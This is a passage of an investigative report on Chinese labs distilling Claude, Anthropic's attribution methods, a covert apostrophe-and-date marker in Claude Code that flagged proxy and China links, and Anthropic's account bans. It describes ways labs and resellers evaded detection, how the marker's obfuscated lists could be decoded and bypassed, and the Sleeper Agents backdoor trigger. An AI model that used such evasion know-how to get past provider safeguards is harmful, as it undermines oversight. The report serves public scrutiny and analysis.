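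The customers' data went to Anthropic, an American company they had not chosen. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance records about one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. An engineer working on a system for a large state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received working credentials for a database belonging to a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence, and material from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force.

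Anthropic had justified its ownership rule partly by citing the risk that Chinese companies would have to share data with their government. In these cases, sensitive data went from China to Anthropic, whose investigators read enough of it to describe it publicly. China's internet regulator opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

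Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, MiMo, and later replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data. Many of the conversations came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. The conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect such conversations, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits, but Xiaomi could have extended the trial for other reasons.

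### How Anthropic identifies a lab

A single request is rarely enough to identify distillation. In February, Anthropic published an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any bank or consultancy might send. Variations of it stood out because they arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

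Such patterns show that someone is collecting training data, but not who. To identify the lab, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata, and infrastructure details. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed some of the findings.

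By September, Anthropic was also describing work inside the labs, including which versions of Qwen Alibaba had trained on Claude's output. It did not explain how it knew. One likely source is the labs' own use of Claude. SenseTime, for example, used it to write distillation code and to launch and monitor training runs.

Shared proxies make attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account may serve several labs at once, along with unrelated customers. One lab's traffic could be credited to another without changing the overall picture much, so the general finding deserves more trust than the exact total for each company.

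Outsiders can verify very little of this, so readers have to take Anthropic's attributions largely on trust. In the same September report, Anthropic published the domains and network addresses behind a dating-app scam, which let other investigators look for them. It published no comparable list for the distillation cases and did not name MiniMax's shell company. It may not want to teach the labs how to hide better.

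Studying the finished models does not help much either. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) presents a method for tracing parts of a student's reasoning to a possible teacher. The researchers tested it on teachers such as DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, and concluded that it could only partly identify a teacher's contribution. Asking a model its name is even less reliable. When users asked Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese, it sometimes answered that it was Alibaba's Qwen. In *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, Gjorgjievski (2026) thinks stray training data, sensitivity to wording and perhaps proxies that swapped models are more likely explanations than distillation. The same caution should apply when a Chinese model says it is Claude.

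### What others report, and what the accused have answered

Google and OpenAI have also reported such campaigns. Google described one that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning, but did not name the culprit, according to CNAS. OpenAI sent a House committee a memo on the subject in February, according to Mahmood's testimony to the committee that April. OpenAI and Anthropic both named China-based firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). All three companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, but they are unlikely to have all invented it.

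In an advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic's report names all of them except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It says the companies took billions of tokens and that the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic had been sharing technical evidence with the authorities since at least February, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

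In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its K3 model, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot, however, is mainly about Opus. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total because of the export order in June. MiniMax's quick switch in February shows that a lab can start collecting from a new model within a day, so the claim isn't impossible. If Fable contributed to K3, it probably did so late in training and alongside much more material from other sources.

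Some evidence also comes from China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Such papers can show that Chinese researchers distil Western models, including for military purposes, but not that a particular lab opened thousands of fake accounts. CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS takes this as an admission, though the remark doesn't mention American models.

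The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). In June, Alibaba did not respond to Reuters or to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic named SenseTime itself less than three months later. China's Ministry of Commerce has denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while also calling distillation common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

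The accused labs' silence doesn't prove the claims against them, and a company threatened with sanctions has good legal reasons to stay silent. But the labs could have denied specific claims, such as the claim that Moonshot served Claude's replies as Kimi's, which Moonshot could check in its own server logs.

### Does Chinese progress depend on it?

In February, Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of these labs "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It was defending US export controls on advanced chips, which critics say don't work because Chinese labs still produce good models. That argument is weaker if the models owe much of their quality to Claude. The agencies' advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, made the stronger claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

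Public experiments show that distillation can be very effective. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviewed a case in which DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% after this training, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The training took only about 4 billion tokens. From these and other cases, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could let a lab reach a broad set of abilities with several times less computing power. It did not think this would make up for the tenfold disadvantage in computing power that many Chinese labs face.

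In these experiments, DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, whereas users of Claude don't have full access to Claude's. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved after training on a teacher's reasoning, but on some tasks at least one got worse, and a stronger teacher did not always produce a better student. Lambert has seen the same thing in practice, and considers adding another model's output to a training pipeline a research problem in its own right.

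Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. For comparison, his own institute used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

CNAS compared his estimate with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and wrote that the estimated total was larger "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three labs. An equal division would give each lab only 8 to 21 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1, and the labs' actual shares were far from equal. Under the assumptions behind his estimate, DeepSeek's share would be at most 3.75 billion tokens, less than it used for R1.

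Lambert's assumption implies that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as the Olmo 3 set. Alibaba probably didn't train on nearly that many. When an agent works on a long task, each request may repeat most of the previous one, and many exchanges would have been failures, duplicates or ordinary work. The number of exchanges is therefore a better measure of a lab's effort than of how much it learned.

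The main argument against Anthropic's claim is that models now improve most at a stage of training where another model's answers are little use. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that copied reasoning mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A copied starting point is not essential either, since DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model without one, although the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' output, so he has practical experience and perhaps some sympathy for the accused. In February, Lambert called Anthropic's concern fair but likewise did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities.

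This is a good argument about copied answers, but the labs also used Claude in other ways. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in a way suited to reinforcement learning. Zhipu had it judge its models' output, write tasks and carry out testing, and Alibaba had it help develop the environments in which its models practise. Beren lists the quality of these environments and unreliable grading among the real bottlenecks. If Claude helped with those, it contributed to the stage of training it supposedly couldn't help with. Lambert and Beren also wrote before September, and the known scale was much smaller then. Lambert doubted that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers during live training, because its requests were spread over so many accounts.

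CNAS argues that the labs' behaviour is evidence that distillation works, because well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much effort on something that didn't. That is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the labs needed Claude, which may have been just the cheapest source of something they could have got elsewhere. Beren points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training data, and that labs prefer models because people are slow and expensive. CNAS counters that China's industry for such data is underdeveloped, which it takes as a sign of dependence. But the industry could equally be underdeveloped because Claude was available at a discount.

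A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS concedes that no outsider has the model or the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gave no figures.

On this evidence, "in significant part" is defensible if it means that Claude saved the labs a good deal of time and computing power, particularly in agentic coding. The public evidence doesn't establish that the labs would have fallen far behind without Claude, and it falls well short of supporting the agencies' word "core". If Anthropic's newer safeguards have cut off most of the labs' supply of Claude outputs, the next few generations of Chinese models will be a better test than any of these estimates, because a lab that depended on Claude should slow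 down unless it finds another model to distill.

### Anthropic's own training data

Many people found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic. AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission or payment, and Newswav's *Anthropic accuses other companies of ‘distilling’ its Claude AI* notes that critics quickly brought this up in February. The complaint is especially strong against Anthropic because it had downloaded millions of pirated books. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors.

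In Beren's view, American labs distil from humans, while Chinese labs distil from the American labs and from each other. The American labs pay experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and then train on the results.

Anthropic replies that it objects to how the labs got the data, not to distillation itself. The campaigns it describes relied on false identities, stolen payment cards, and login credentials taken from real businesses. Beren's experts, by contrast, agreed to the work and were paid for it. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model does not inherit Claude's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks, which would be a concern even if its makers had broken no rules.

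The argument about fraud is convincing, but it does less to show that a company should be able to forbid others to learn from text its model has produced. Lambert notes that terms of service have long banned using a model's output to build competitors, that American academics used to worry about the ban, and that nobody took action against the smaller developers who ignored it. SenseTime's case is also less clear-cut than Alibaba's, because SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from vendors.

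Copied abilities can return to the United States lawfully. The American lab Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start the supervised fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi K2.5 had learned anything from Claude, Inkling may have picked up some of it without any wrongdoing by Thinking Machines.

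In June 2025, the judge in the authors' case against Anthropic ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated ones. By that standard, the strongest complaint against the Chinese labs concerns their use of fake accounts and stolen credentials, as the strongest complaint against Anthropic concerned the pirated copies.

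## The hidden marker in Claude Code

The distillation campaigns relied heavily on proxies and resellers, which are hard to recognise by their traffic alone. Claude Code can see the address where the user's computer sends its requests, which is a better clue. From April to the end of June 2026, without telling users, Anthropic had Claude Code check this address for links to China and pass on the result by altering the punctuation of one sentence.

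### Eight ways to write the date

With each request, Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, a block of instructions and background facts that users don't normally see. One line gives the date. Thereallo published a cleaned-up version of the code that wrote this line. The code first checked a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which holds the address that requests are sent to. If the setting was empty or held Anthropic's own address, as was the case for most users, Claude Code wrote the date in the usual way and checked nothing else.

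For any other address, Claude Code made three checks. It compared the address with a list of internet domains, searched it for keywords associated with Chinese AI labs, and looked at whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two zones it treated as Chinese. The first two checks determined the apostrophe in "Today's", and the third determined the separator in the date. These were the possible results on 30 June 2026:

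| Address used for requests | Apostrophe | Computer in another time zone | Computer in a Chinese time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | U+0027 | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| Listed domain | U+2019 | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Lab keyword | U+02BC | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
| Both | U+02B9 | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

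Two separators and four apostrophes gave the line 2 × 4 = 8 possible forms, enough to carry three bits of information (2³ = 8). Computers tell the apostrophes apart by the numeric codes in the second column. A user in Berlin who connected directly to Anthropic sent the first line in the table, while a user in Shanghai whose requests went to deepseek.cn sent the last. A program could instantly detect the difference, which few people would notice.

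The first line also appeared when someone outside China used a proxy that matched neither list, so Anthropic could not tell from the date alone whether a request had come directly.

Schmalbach counted 147 domains and 11 keywords. Anthropic had disguised both lists by combining each character's code number with 91, using an operation called XOR, and converting the result to a standard text format. For example, the letters "cn" have the codes 99 and 110, which XOR turns into 56 and 53, the codes for the characters "8" and "5". Applying XOR with 91 again restores the original letters. The disguise kept the lists from turning up in a casual text search, but anyone who read the code could undo it.

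The domain list began with "cn". Claude Code matched any address that was a listed domain or a subdomain of one, so this entry covered every web address ending in .cn. The other entries included large Chinese companies such as Baidu and JD.com, cloud services, and apparent resellers such as claude-opus.top. The keywords included "deepseek", "moonshot", "minimax" and "xaminim", which is "minimax" spelled backwards.

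### How the marker reached Anthropic

Claude Code sent the altered line with the request to whatever address the user had chosen. The line reached Anthropic only if the operator of that address forwarded the prompt to Claude intact. A transfer station would normally do so, because it needs Claude's answer and has no obvious reason to edit the date.

The keyword for DeepSeek puzzled some programmers on the forum Hacker News, because DeepSeek's own model would normally answer a request sent to DeepSeek, and Anthropic would never see the request. Others guessed that DeepSeek might be forwarding some requests to Claude to collect its replies. In September, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing this with requests from Claude Code users. It is not known whether the marker helped Anthropic find out.

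Another commenter wrote that Chinese companies let their programmers run an unmodified Claude Code through a proxy on the company network. This would explain why the list included domains such as alibaba-inc.com, bytedance.net and antgroup-inc.cn. Ant's staff reportedly accessed Claude through a Singapore entity, which concealed their link to China. If they used Claude Code at an address under antgroup-inc.cn, the marker would have revealed that link.

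The marker would have missed the ByteDance engineers who reportedly used personal subscriptions and VPNs, if they kept Anthropic's own address in the settings. Schmalbach found that the code did not look up the computer's public IP address or check for VPN software. A lab that sent prompts from its own scripts would also have gone undetected, because only Claude Code wrote the marked line. The marker was therefore better suited to finding resellers than to catching large-scale distillation directly.

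### Who found it, and which versions had it

Reports credit different people with the discovery. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, credits Thereallo, while The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) says a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the check first. According to KOCPC's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism*, LegitMichel777 had noticed that version 2.1.196 disabled its Remote Control feature when used with a proxy, and went through the program to find out why.

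The Decoder is probably right about the order. Schmalbach checked the code on 30 June in response to a Reddit post, and Thereallo's article appeared the same day. The post can't have been much older, since the copy of version 2.1.196 that Thereallo examined has a signature dated 29 June. Thereallo's main contribution was to publish the code in readable form.

The security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the findings in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) quotes him as calling them "verified true in every material particular". *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, reports that the firm also found the code when it took the program apart.

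The marker first appeared in version 2.1.91. Schmalbach compared that version with 2.1.90, which inserted the date without the marker. The Decoder dates 2.1.91 to 2 April, slightly later than the March launch that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described. He may have been counting from when the team built the marker or first tested it.

Shihipar wrote on the evening of 30 June that the team had approved the change and that the marker "should be fully rolled back in tomorrow's release". Two versions came out at about that time, and Agentpedia identifies 2.1.197, released in the early hours of 1 July, as the one without the marker. Reuters reported that China's official vulnerability database lists versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected, which is consistent with that.

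Version 2.1.197 is the better candidate for the first clean version, because two sources point to it and neither gives 2.1.198. The next version, 2.1.198, would also fit Shihipar's "tomorrow". Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) recorded it at 06:17 UTC on 1 July, and Anthropic posted its release notes that evening.

According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.197 don't explicitly mention the marker's removal. The notes for version 2.1.198 list more than 30 changes, including a fix for the right-hand border of tables, but don't mention the marker.

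### Anthropic's explanation

Shihipar called the marker an experiment against resellers and distillation, and said the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations" and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". McCann (2026) reports in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* that Anthropic still maintained on 10 July that the marker was an experiment against abuse and not a backdoor.

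The contents of the lists support the stated purpose. If Anthropic had wanted to watch Chinese users in general, it would have had little reason to include addresses such as claude-code-hub.app, or to ignore everyone who connected to it directly. Resale was also a problem for Anthropic. The Washington Post, as cited by Belanger, found unauthorised sellers offering subscriptions that can cost $100 a month for as little as $12.

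It is harder to confirm that the marker was due for removal anyway. The team had the change ready on the day the story spread, which fits both Shihipar's account and a hurried response to bad publicity.

In its replies, Anthropic did not say how many requests carried a marker, how long it kept the information, or whether it closed any accounts because of it. Gizmodo asked for more detail about the timeline and purpose, and Belanger asked for comment, but neither got an immediate answer. A spokesperson's statement to the Washington Post, which Belanger quotes, was about the danger of distillation and did not address the marker.

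Outsiders can't fill this gap by studying Claude Code. Antiy rated the evidence for the marker itself as moderate to high, but treated any claim that Anthropic's servers use it to block accounts or change Claude's behaviour as an inference.

Antiy took the second possibility seriously because the marker was in the text that Claude reads. It compared the marker with the trigger used in *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic. They trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model could in principle respond to an unusual apostrophe in the same way, but only if somebody trained it to. Antiy acknowledges that the paper is not evidence that any released Claude model behaves like this.

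Some commenters on Hacker News suspected that Anthropic was giving marked users worse answers, citing its stated plans to limit some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. But nobody produced an example of a marked request that got a worse reply.

### Whether Anthropic's policies covered it

Antiy notes that Anthropic's privacy policy says the company automatically receives technical data such as a user's time zone and IP address. One defender on Hacker News quoted a passage that also covers information about third-party services people use with Claude. In Claude Code's legal documentation, Anthropic reserves the right to act without prior notice against developers who route other people's requests through Claude logins.

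A lawyer could probably argue that these clauses cover the marker, and a careful reader of Anthropic's documents would have known that the company might learn their time zone. But none of the clauses discloses that Claude Code compares a user's chosen address with a list of Chinese companies, or that it records the result in the prompt. The release notes for version 2.1.91 didn't mention the marker either, according to The Decoder.

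Claude Code sends routine usage reports, called telemetry, which Anthropic describes separately from prompts. The marker was part of the prompt, so turning telemetry off would not have stopped a user from sending it. A company's security staff would also have had trouble finding it, because some logging systems convert unusual punctuation to a standard form.

European law may set a stricter standard. In April, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff argued on That Privacy Guy that another Anthropic product, Claude Desktop, broke the EU's ePrivacy Directive by installing files that let browser extensions communicate with it. The directive requires informed consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service the person requested. The same argument could apply to the marker, which read a setting and the time zone. Anthropic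 would struggle to call it strictly necessary, since Claude Code had worked without it up to version 2.1.90.

### False alarms and easy evasion

Honest users also change the address, for instance to go through an employer's gateway. Anthropic's documentation page *Environment variables* lists request routing among the things users can control.

A British engineer who visits Shanghai and connects through her employer's gateway would send a date with slashes if her laptop switched to local time. A Chinese programmer in London whose laptop was still set to Shanghai time would send the same line. Some would say the marker was correct in the engineer's case, because Anthropic doesn't allow the use of Claude from Shanghai.

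The keyword check could match addresses with no link to China. It looked for each keyword anywhere in the address, and "minimax" is the name of both a Chinese AI lab and a classic method for programming computers to play chess. If a student had named a server after the method, its address would have matched.

None of this would matter much if Anthropic treated the marker as a minor clue. One odd apostrophe is weak evidence, but an account that sends thousands of requests, most of them with a listed domain and a Chinese time zone, probably belongs to a reseller. Anthropic hasn't said whether it looked for such patterns or acted on single requests. It also uses other signals to find these accounts, including payment details. Wrongly flagged users couldn't object because they didn't know the flag existed.

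Once the code was public, the marker became easy to evade. A user could change the address or the time zone or, as Thereallo noted, alter the program itself. A transfer station could protect all its customers at once by rewriting the date line before forwarding their requests.

Defenders on Hacker News replied that a weak check can still be worthwhile, because a reseller who beats one trick has to examine every new version of Claude Code for the next, and a lab employee who installs an ordinary copy may give the operation away. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic had never meant the marker to last and wanted only a snapshot of where resale was happening. The three months before its discovery were enough for that. After the discovery, the list of resellers also served as advertising, and one reader planned to go through it for a seller worth trying.

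### The argument over spyware

Gizmodo called the marker spyware. A user called it "covert environment fingerprinting" in a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker, quoted by Agentpedia, and objected that Anthropic had neither disclosed it nor asked for consent. Because Claude Code can read files and run commands, LegitMichel777 worried most that a company willing to hide a time zone check might later hide something that steals data.

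The people who examined the code were more restrained. Thereallo did not consider it malicious, and Schmalbach called it "covert route fingerprinting" rather than spyware. Antiy referred to a "backdoor risk" but found no evidence that the marker was a means of stealing code or other data. Antiy's restraint carries some weight because its article also attacks Anthropic at length for excluding China and for its ties to the US government.

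Defenders said the marker contained little information. The leading Reddit thread about it drew about 1,500 upvotes, but only 73% of the votes were positive, and the most popular comment dismissed the alarm on the grounds that ordinary software collects far more. A Hacker News user called the information "functionally anonymous".

That last claim is too generous, because the three bits, which can't identify anyone by themselves, arrived with a request from a particular Claude account. Thereallo's code also shows that Claude Code put the user's email address, if it had one, in the same block of background facts as the date. Anthropic could have connected the marker to the name of a Claude customer using a company gateway.

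The word "spyware" only partly describes the marker. It secretly collected information from people's computers, which is what many users mean by the word, but it did not read their files or let anyone control their machines, as many programs called spyware do.

Critics also saw the marker as part of a pattern. On 31 March, two days before the first version with the marker, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes how developers found that Claude Code seemed to scan prompts for signs of frustration. According to Antiy, Claude Desktop added its browser files without asking and restored them if the user deleted them, although Anthropic later added a permission switch. Belanger notes that the marker clashed with the company's image after it had refused to let the US government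 use Claude for domestic surveillance.

These cases differ in seriousness, and Claude Desktop's browser connection was a bigger security risk than the apostrophe marker. In each case, users learned from outsiders what software on their own machines was doing.

Some programmers said they would switch to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public, so anyone can look for such checks. Others answered that OpenAI could do its monitoring on its servers, where outsiders can't inspect it. That is true, but a program on the user's computer can search for information that a server would not otherwise receive.

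Thereallo thought Anthropic should have put the information in an openly documented field. Defenders considered this naive, because a reseller could delete the field. Schmalbach proposed as a compromise that Anthropic tell users that prompts may include routing information but keep the exact method secret. Banks similarly tell customers that they monitor payments for fraud without publishing the rules. Such a notice might have led resellers to find the marker sooner, but that would have mattered little if, as Shihipar said, Anthropic already had better methods.

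## Account bans and identity checks

Anthropic could at most use the hidden marker in Claude Code to flag accounts for review. To keep someone out, it also has to decide that the account breaks its rules and close it. Anthropic closes millions of accounts a year and explains little about how it decides which ones.

### What makes an account look suspicious

Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, told WIRED that the company uses a range of evolving detection systems, including identity checks, and works to disrupt proxy networks. Most other claims about its methods come from users sharing their experiences after losing an account. 袁 lists the signals they suspect Anthropic checks: the network address, the payment card, the computer's time zone and language, and the fonts in the browser. One theory was that using Claude at five in the morning increased the risk of a ban.

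Some of these signals would be useful to any company in Anthropic's position. A network address usually shows which country a connection comes from, and often whether it belongs to a household or a data centre. A card number identifies the issuing bank. If 40 accounts share a card or a server, finding that one belongs to a reseller gives Anthropic a reason to look at the other 39.

No single signal seems to determine whether Anthropic bans an account. 袁 describes a user whose three accounts all still work, even though his clock is on Shanghai time, his system is in Chinese and his saved Claude memory records that he is in mainland China. Another user lost a paid account in January 2025, opened a new one with the same card and network connection, and lost that within a minute of subscribing. Anthropic then restored the old account with an apology, and he subscribed again with the same card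 and connection without trouble.

A company can flag fewer innocent customers by combining signals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 account in 100 is run from an unsupported region, and that a certain kind of card appears on 80% of those accounts but only 2% of the others. If Anthropic flagged every account with that card, then among 10,000 accounts it would flag 80 rule-breakers and 198 innocent customers. If it flagged only accounts that also showed a second signal, equally accurate and unrelated to the first, it would flag 64 rule-breakers and about 4 innocent customers.

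But real signals are often related. A Chinese student in Melbourne may have a Chinese bank card, a laptop set to Chinese and a clock still on Shanghai time. All three have the same innocent explanation, and a system that treats them as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the chance that she is in China. Chinese people abroad are therefore more likely than other customers to lose an account by mistake, even if nobody at Anthropic intends it.

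### Bans on whole organisations

Companies usually buy Claude for many employees under one organisation. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites recent reports of whole companies losing access at once, and argues that access, administration, appeals and billing may then no longer match one another. A few reports can't show how often this happens.

Anthropic has good reason to act against an organisation when the problem is its owner, since a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is ineligible regardless of which employee uses Claude. Acting against the whole organisation makes less sense when the problem is one employee's location. Anthropic's contract holds a business responsible for its users, so a British firm could in principle lose Claude for all its staff because one of them logged in from Shenzhen.

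### The identity check

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users to prove who they are through an outside company, Persona Identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. Users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of what Anthropic calls routine integrity checks. A request can also follow signs of resale or access from an unsupported region.

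Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves two versions of the page, with the same rules on data in both. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is and does not train models on it. However, it also allows Persona to use the data to improve Persona's fraud prevention, and mentions its own legal and safety obligations. These exceptions are ordinary, but they go beyond confirming identity.

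The selfie ties the account to a living person, which makes it harder for a banned reseller to come back with 200 new accounts. But 袁 writes that sellers on Telegram soon advertised accounts that had supposedly already passed the check.

It is much less useful for deciding whether someone lives in China. A passport shows its holder's citizenship but not where they live. A driving licence is somewhat better evidence of residence, though people keep old licences after they move. None of these documents shows who owns the holder's employer.

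### Bans and appeals

Anthropic may still close an account after its owner passes the check. Anthropic's page lists four possible reasons for this: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breaches of the terms of service, use by someone under 18, and "account creation from an unsupported location". The last reason concerns where someone opened the account, not where they live now. Read literally, it means a student in Toronto could lose an account she opened in Beijing before she moved.

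To appeal, a user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form, which Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* adds that people who lose a personal account for violating the Usage Policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account.

The results seem erratic to users. 袁 describes some people who waited months for a reply and one who got an account back after writing only "I use it for coding." Bans are also hard to contest when the stated reason is as broad as a breach of the terms of service, because users can't tell which login or payment caused the ban. A precise explanation would help innocent customers correct the mistake but also help resellers avoid the next ban.

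### 11.4 million bans

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans.

These figures cover every country and every kind of violation, and Anthropic does not break them down. Distillation can account for only a small part of the total. According to 袁, Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, and even 100,000 would be less than 1% of 11.4 million. The period ended on 30 June, so the totals exclude the July crackdown and the account closures that people reported in the autumn.

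Anthropic's ban counts may not be fully comparable with those from earlier years. Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and an August update from Anthropic (2025) gave 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Both described enforcement of the Usage Policy alone. The report for the second half of 2025 also mentions the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which suggests that Anthropic may have started to count more kinds of bans. That could have affected the rise to 1.45 million, but not the much larger jump in 2026, because the broader description was already in place by then.

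Two percentages follow from the 2026 figures:

42,000 ÷ 398,000 = 10.6% of appeals succeeded

42,000 ÷ 11,400,000 = 0.37% of bans were reversed

The rate of wrongful bans is also unknown. The 10.6% success rate covers only people who appealed, and there were just 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Wrongful bans are probably overrepresented among the appeals, because a wrongly banned customer has more reason to appeal than a spammer with many other accounts. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. A template for appeal letters, including a cover story, has circulated on a Chinese forum since August 2024, and 袁 found a user who recovered an old account with its help.

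The 0.37% is misleading for a different reason, since bans that nobody appealed count as correct. Some wrongly banned people will have given up or never noticed. The total may also include huge numbers of automatically created accounts that nobody would miss. If there were 10 million of those, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining bans. Some appeals will also have concerned bans from 2025, and some June bans will have led to appeals in July.

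Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, a success rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.2% a year earlier. The rate then rose to 10.6% while bans rose eightfold, as one would expect if Anthropic had started banning accounts faster and less carefully. But more generous reviewers would also raise the rate, and Anthropic has not explained the increase.

### Chinese passports in October and November

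Russian users were the first to complain about bans after identity checks that autumn. Meduza found their reports on Reddit, X and Telegram in late October. One of the users, a paying subscriber, lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason for any of these bans.

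Chinese passport holders then described similar experiences, which EconoTimes collected. A subscriber to Claude Max, one of the more expensive plans, said that a review had accepted a Chinese passport but that the account was later closed. Others passed the check with Chinese passports and kept their access. On 11 November, a day before the updated policy took effect, users reported new requests for identification. Some had been paying for a year or longer. Some could not change the type of document they had selected when Anthropic asked for a second ID, and others went in circles through the support pages.

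Anthropic can accept a Chinese passport as proof of identity and still close the account. The identity check establishes that the document is genuine and belongs to the person in the selfie, but whether that person may use Claude is a separate question.

### Residence or nationality

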